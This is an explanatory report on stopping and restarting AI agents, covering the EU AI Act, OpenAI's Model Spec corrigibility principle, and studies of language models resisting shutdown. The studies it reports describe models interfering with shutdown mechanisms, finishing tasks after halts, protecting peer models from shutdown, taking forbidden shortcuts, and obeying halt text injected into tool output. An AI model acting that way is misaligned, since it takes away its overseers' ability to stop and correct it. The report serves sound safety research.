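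An escalator comes close to the rule of obeying any halt. The law lets anyone press the stop button because the danger is easy to see and stopping is usually safe, though a sudden stop without cause can injure riders. Giving everyone this authority doesn't ensure that anyone will use it. In February 2026, at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt caught in the steps. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later.

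An AI agent may use a model from one company, a cloud service from another and tools from several more, while working for a customer who controls none of them. Any of these companies may be able to stop part of the activity while the rest continues. For example, the storage agent's owner could revoke its password, but if the agent had already passed the job to a second agent, that one might keep deleting files.

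Perez also examined about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. Two language models from different laboratories coded each incident independently, and he kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. Where someone might have stopped it, they mostly lacked the legal authority in cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, and mostly lacked the technical means in cases involving physical harm or AI agents. These findings depend on the two models' judgements about what people could have done, so they are better evidence that both gaps exist than of their exact size.

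The law has done little to settle who has the authority to halt an AI system. Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully sets out how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may run again. He found no AI-specific instrument in the United States that gives anyone the power to halt a system in operation.

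The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring, in Article 14(4)(e), that the person overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". In principle, this covers the problem of the half-finished job. The provider must build the button, and the organisation using the system must make sure that someone oversees it. Under Article 26(5), that organisation must also suspend use when it has reason to think the system poses certain risks. But Perez finds that the Act leaves open who may order a suspension, what evidence they need and when the system may start again. A company could comply with Article 14 and still have an agent that stops for anyone who copies the engineer's display name.

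He proposes a duty to keep a working means of stopping an AI agent at every point where someone could halt it, and emergency public powers over the computing infrastructure it runs on. He also wants regulators and independent evaluators to have access to the evidence they need. Having several stopping points would help the storage agent's owner if one failed or an attacker captured it. It would also give impostors more ways to halt the agent, so each stopping point would need its own check on who was using it.

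### Who may order a restart

A message saying that the problem is solved and the agent can restart needs stronger proof than the halt did. Suppose a genuine halt has established that the legal department needs the files. If the restart order is also genuine, someone has made copies and the deletion is now worth +10. If it is false, the deletion is still worth −20. The agent should restart only if the chance that the order is genuine exceeds two in three, whereas the threshold for accepting a random halt is one in six. A company can therefore reasonably let many people stop an agent but very few restart it.

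The same reasoning applies to an agent that pauses, finds that the halt was false and resumes on its own. Waiting for the engineer's confirmation would be safer, and was also worth twice as much in the earlier example. If she is often unavailable, the company has to decide whether the lost work matters more than a wrong restart.

These questions can be unclear even between a government and a large company. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The company thought the order was mistaken. It argued that the weakness that prompted the order was narrow and already known, and that any such power should come from a clear and fair process set out in law. It complied anyway, as the third position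 would have an agent do when a halt is authorised but mistaken.

Access returned in stages, and Anthropic released Fable 5 worldwide again on 1 July after training a filter to block the demonstrated weakness. Perez points out that this gradual restart depended on evidence, and that existing rules about stopping AI almost entirely neglect restarting it.

### What developers tell their models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI released a new edition of its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the new edition with August's, the document now has a separate principle on supporting human oversight and correction. OpenAI placed this principle at the root level, the highest, which no instruction in a conversation can override.

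The principle requires the model to remain corrigible. It must cooperate when people with authority monitor, correct, replace or shut it down, and follow their instructions to pause or abandon a task. It must not hide relevant information, obstruct a correction or evade oversight, directly or indirectly. The same applies to people's control over future models. If the model disagrees with a decision, it should object through proper channels where these exist. The August edition already told models not to make escaping shutdown a goal, but it had no separate section on cooperating with oversight.

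This is close to the third position. The Spec states that the model's judgement can be wrong even when the model is confident, and that it doesn't take priority over legitimate decisions by the people responsible for governing the model. An agent that is 99% sure the backups are junk should still stop if the head of IT tells it to. But the agent owes this duty to people *with authority*, so it has to know who they are.

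The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by their source (OpenAI, 2025). The Spec's own root rules come first, followed by messages from OpenAI, then the developer who built the application, then the user. Tool output, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them some. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds this chain of command fundamentally unchanged in the new edition.

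Under this ranking, a halt from another AI agent that reaches the model as tool output is only information. If the company wants its storage agent to obey a monitor's messages, it has to say so in the developer's instructions. Otherwise, the monitor has to block the action before it runs, as Claude Code's does. The ranking also protects the agent from the hidden email instruction, since text inside an email is only information too.

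In the 2025 edition, the application assigns each message its role as system, developer or user, and the model can't change that. A stranger gains no authority by writing in a document the agent reads that he is the engineer. But if he gets into her account, his messages carry her authority. OpenAI also acknowledges that a model working in a developer's application can't know whether the user and the developer are the same person. The ranking sets how much authority each channel has, but the company still has to control who can use each channel.

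Two provisions in the 2025 text could cause trouble if a model applied them to halts. One lets the model set aside an instruction that it suspects is mistaken. Applied to a halt, this would amount to the second position, though the new root principle appears to prevent it when the halt comes from a person with authority. The other provision makes a developer's instruction override a user's. If the developer had told the storage agent to finish its clean-up every night and a user told it to stop, the outcome could depend on whether that user had authority under the new principle.

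Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomes the Spec's new section on oversight. He also points out a new note that the model shouldn't get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly, so a storage agent that has accepted a halt shouldn't ask a second agent to finish the deletion. He thinks the difference between the Spec's rules of action and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue, has if anything grown.

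In one of the Spec's new examples, described in Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a user has authorised ChatGPT to pay a supplier's regular invoices under $5,000 without asking. ChatGPT must still stop if there is a problem with the supplier's bank details. This resembles the rule of pausing to verify, although the doubt is about who will receive the money, not who sent a halt. A short delay usually does little harm, but paying the wrong account may be impossible to undo.

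These documents describe OpenAI's aims. When the company published the new edition, it said its current models didn't yet fully reflect that edition and that it was exploring new ways to train them to absorb the principles, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

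## What current AI systems do when told to stop

The agents in the off-switch games have explicit beliefs about U and an aim that their designers chose. A storage agent built today would probably run on a language model, which has no variable for U and never calculates Δ. Its behaviour comes from training on text, tasks and people's ratings of its answers. The games could still describe that behaviour if the agent acted as though it weighed the value of the job against the reliability of whoever was stopping it.

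### The experiment that seems to be missing

An experimenter could test this by telling a model how often its overseer makes mistakes and how likely the backups are to be junk, then recording whether it waits for her. With the storage agent's usual numbers, an agent following the information view would stop waiting once her error rate passed one in three, while one following the third position would wait whatever her error rate. A non-exhaustive search found no experiment that varies either quantity for language models in an off-switch game.

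Engineers can program an AI system to defer when it is uncertain. The agent in *ReDAct* (2026) has a small language model and a larger, more reliable one, and it passes a decision to the larger model when the small one is too uncertain. As in off-switch games, the decision goes to a better-informed party, but nobody halts the agent. Ordinary language models have no such rule, so whether doubt about a task makes them more likely to stop when told to is an open question.

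In the experiments that exist, researchers send a model a request to stop, then record what it does. They vary the channel, the wording and the stated reason, and some of the results are relevant to the three positions.

### A halt in the middle of a job

In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) told agents to stop while they were using read-only commands to check a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest processes. After its first or second command, each agent received a notice telling it to issue no further commands and report what it had done. The notice appeared either at the end of the command's output or as a message in the conversation. Munirathinam did 20 runs with each method, split between two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

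| Where the halt appeared | Runs that mentioned it | Runs that stopped |
|---|---|---|
| In the command's output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| As a message in the conversation | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The channel used to send the halt instruction determined whether the models noticed it, but they didn't stop in either case. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was most of the remaining job. Those that noticed the instruction tended to finish the job before mentioning it.

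When Munirathinam again put the halt in the command output, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs (80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 94%), while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. Gemini completed the job in all ten runs without a halt, so the stops were not just cases of it finishing early. The first experiment's result of zero stops therefore holds for the two models it tested but not for language models in general.

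The experiment also can't show what these models would do halfway through deleting files, because its task, a health check, was harmless. Finishing it risked nothing and produced a useful report, so even an agent that estimated U correctly might have carried on. Munirathinam accepts that an agent that runs two more read-only commands and then reports the halt may be winding down rather than defying it.

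In a separate test of authority, the server displayed a notice before the job began that automated agents must not use it. GPT-4o withdrew in all five runs, but in only one of five when its system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) said that the owner had authorised the check. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Code withdrew every time, with or without this claim, although Claude Code had only two runs of each kind. GPT-4o's usual withdrawal rate was 75% in a later test with 20 runs, so the drop from five to one probably overstates the claim's effect.

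GPT-4o's response was right if the claim was true, but GPT-4o had no way to check it. Claude Code treated the server's notice as better evidence than a second-hand claim of permission. That makes it harder for both impostors and the real owner to persuade the agent to override a restriction.

Munirathinam then moved the decision to stop from the model to a program around the agent, which read each tool result and ended the run as soon as it found the halt marker. The program stopped 120 of 120 runs across six models. Without it, the models stopped in 28 of 120 runs on the same task, and Gemini accounted for 20 of those. The perfect score is a result of the design, because the program ends the run whatever the model produces, much like the override module that Carey recommends. The program can't stop an agent running outside it. It also acts on the marker alone, so anyone who can get the marker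 into a tool result can stop the agent.

Munirathinam worked alone, ran most cells between 2 and 20 times, and mostly tested models from 2024 and 2025. The differences between models are large enough to take seriously, but the exact percentages are not reliable.

### How much the wording matters

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Partway through a series of simple maths problems, the models were warned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some interfered with the shutdown mechanism and went on to answer more problems.

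According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when their instructions didn't tell them to allow it. Adding that instruction to the user's message cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to allow shutdown even if it interfered with the task brought its rate to 67%, and telling it that this instruction took priority over all others brought the rate to 2%.

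Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey an instruction not to interfere with shutdown when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. This is a problem for companies that deploy agents, because they would normally put a standing rule about shutdown in the system prompt, and OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a developer's instructions above a user's. Among the versions that explicitly told models not to interfere, the highest rate of resistance was 97%.

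*Revisiting the shutdown problem* gives four reasons to interpret these results cautiously. Nothing harmful depended on the shutdown, the study used a single task, and once the models were instructed to comply, most of the resistance came from Grok 4. Finally, a team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by telling them exactly how to comply. The models still complied when the instructions said that a more capable system would replace them.

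These are good reasons not to infer that future systems will resist shutdown during a catastrophe, the inference that *Revisiting the shutdown problem* examines. They are less reassuring to a company choosing an agent to work on its files. If one sentence can move a model's rate of resistance from around 90% to zero, testing the model with one set of instructions is little help in predicting what it will do with another.

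### Newer models and signed requests

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of 2026 models in *ShutdownMod*. They took records of agents at work, cut each one off partway through, added a request to stop and had a model respond. The records came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line jobs), and from real developers' sessions with coding agents (SWE-chat). Seven models each faced six kinds of request at ten points in 50 tasks from each source, for a total of 63,000 planned tests.

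The models could pause and have a controller check the stop request's signature before deciding whether to comply. They resisted, by postponing, refusing or carrying on with the task, in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 resisted in at most about 0.3% of tests on each benchmark. Qwen 3.8 27B, whose weights are public, resisted in 11.7% of tests on Terminal-Bench.

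These rates leave out replies that neither stopped nor did any work, such as empty or badly formatted ones. Although such replies aren't resistance, Biyani and colleagues did count them as failures in a second set of runs without signatures. For both sets, the next table gives the share of Terminal-Bench requests that didn't lead to a registered stop. (The first column is a new calculation from their figures.) The last column comes from a third test, in which stopping was a mistake because they had hidden the request to stop inside a file or query result that the agent was reading.

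| Model | No stop, signature available | No stop, no signature | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

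Six of the seven models stopped more reliably when they could check a signature. DeepSeek did much worse, perhaps because it often got the required reply format wrong. In the runs with signatures, the models were also told the stop procedure in advance and reminded that they could verify the request, so the signature may not account for all of the improvement.

When a halt request has no signature, the models' behaviour resembles different rules from the comparison of what an agent should do when it doubts the sender. Gemini 3.1 Pro comes close to obeying any halt, since it stopped for 96% of the operator's requests and most of the hidden ones. Fable 5 is nearer to obeying only recognised principals. It ignored all but one of the hidden requests, but failed to stop for almost a quarter of the operator's. The ranking is rough because each model received only 32 hidden requests, all worded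 the same way. Every completed signature check on the benchmarks came back positive, so these tests don't show how well the tool would protect a model from a forged halt.

The hidden requests change how to interpret the 80% that Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved in Munirathinam's experiment, because that halt also arrived in a tool's output. A model that stops for text it finds there is easier for its operator to stop, and probably for an attacker too.

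Some models verified that a request was genuine and carried on anyway. Such cases made up 61% of the resistance on SWE-chat, but models had verified the request in 74% of all SWE-chat tests. By this report's calculation from these figures, they resisted about 1.1% of the requests they had verified and 2.0% of the rest. Models chose whether to verify, so verifying may not have caused the difference.

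Models' responses to different reasons for stopping weakly support the information view. With signatures available, models resisted least (between 0.3% and 1.1% of the time) when the stated reason was that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the result. That reason gives the agent direct evidence that U is no longer positive. A scheduled shutdown gives no such evidence, and models resisted it 6.4% of the time on Terminal-Bench. But the six requests differed in several ways at once, and without signatures, models resisted least when the stated reason was an emergency halt by a human overseer, which relies mostly on authority.

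OpenAI's models seem to have become easier to stop. GPT-5.6-Sol stopped for 96% of unsigned requests on Terminal-Bench, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped in none of Munirathinam's 40 runs. Part of the gap may come from the tests, because Biyani and colleagues gave models a specific command for stopping. Not all newer models stop reliably, though. In a smaller test with one plain, unsigned request for each of 50 SWE-bench tasks, Claude Opus 5 always complied, but Claude Sonnet 5 failed to comply 44% of the time. None of these tests included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

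### Why models don't stop

Biyani and colleagues used another AI model to sort the reasons that models gave for resisting. The table lists the most common reasons and the share of resisting replies that gave each one.

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 24% | 9% |
| The request looks suspicious | 8% | 39% | 21% |
| The task comes first | 12% | 22% | 26% |
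| The work is nearly finished | 14% | 5% | 8% |
| Agrees to stop, but uses the command for postponing | 2% | 0% | 19% |

A model's stated reason may not be what produced its behaviour. Even so, nearly a fifth of the "resistance" on SWE-chat (last row) was probably a mistake about which command to use. Suspicion was most common when the request described a production emergency, and it accounted for 71% of the resistance to that request on Terminal-Bench. A detailed reason for stopping can therefore make a genuine halt look like an attack. Most of the suspicious replies on Terminal-Bench came from Qwen, and few of them came after a signature check.

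**Failure to keep track.** A model can't obey a halt it hasn't registered, and this was the problem when Munirathinam put the halt in the command output. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) reports a related weakness in agents that navigate websites. Six capable models often kept working from outdated assumptions after a user added to, revised or withdrew a request. An agent with this problem may keep working after a halt without any tendency to resist, and a more noticeable halt would help.

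**Task pressure.** OpenAI's models can't have lost track of the halt in the 20 runs where they mentioned it and finished the job anyway. Training rewards models for completing tasks, and an agent that treats the task as its only goal has the same reason to keep going as Omohundro's chess robot. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested this kind of pressure more carefully by giving ten models seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. In some tasks, the shortcut meant interfering with a planned shutdown.

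The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%, and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these. Blocking the official procedure, so that the models could complete the task only by taking a shortcut, raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. Whether obeying means failing the task seems to matter more than how urgent the task sounds. These figures cover several kinds of shortcut, so they aren't rates of shutdown resistance.

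If a user asks a model to finish every maths problem and also to allow a shutdown, the model has to work out which request matters more. Clearer wording had a large effect on o3 and GPT-5, which suggests that unclear instructions explain most of their resistance to shutdown. They explain much less of what happened when an agent was told to halt and issue no further commands, or when a model had verified a plain request to terminate.

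This explanation and task pressure could both be true, because a clearer sentence may work by changing what the model treats as its goal. Adding that sentence is easy when the designer has foreseen the conflict, but the storage agent's designer would have to foresee every such conflict.

A sudden shutdown notice in the middle of easy maths problems may look like part of a puzzle, and a model might role-play a response, as a character in a story would. Biyani and colleagues had two other models rate how likely each record was to be a test. The benchmark records averaged above 0.94 and the SWE-chat records 0.79, about the same as records of real use. If models resisted only when they recognised a test, they should have resisted least on SWE-chat, but they resisted less on SWE-bench. The comparison is loose because the tasks and scoring rules also differed, and the judges' ratings don't show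 what the tested models had recognised.

**Learned goals.** The most worrying possibility is that training has given models a preference for continuing to run, whatever their current task. A 2023 study by Ethan Perez and colleagues, cited in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), found that models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown in questionnaires. Answers to a questionnaire are weak evidence about behaviour. Potter, Crispino and colleagues, in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), found that all eight models they evaluated sometimes acted to protect another AI model from shutdown without being instructed to.

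That finding is hard to explain by task pressure alone. But the DeepMind team's models accepted shutdown even when they had been told about their replacement, so if they had a preference for survival, a clear instruction outweighed it. The evidence for task pressure and unclear instructions is currently stronger, partly because researchers can change a task or reword an instruction and measure the difference more easily than they can remove a goal that a model may have acquired in training.

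This kind of test could also miss a learned goal. Biyani and colleagues gave models ordinary jobs and measured what they did after a request to stop arrived. They point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending the request would score as fully compliant.
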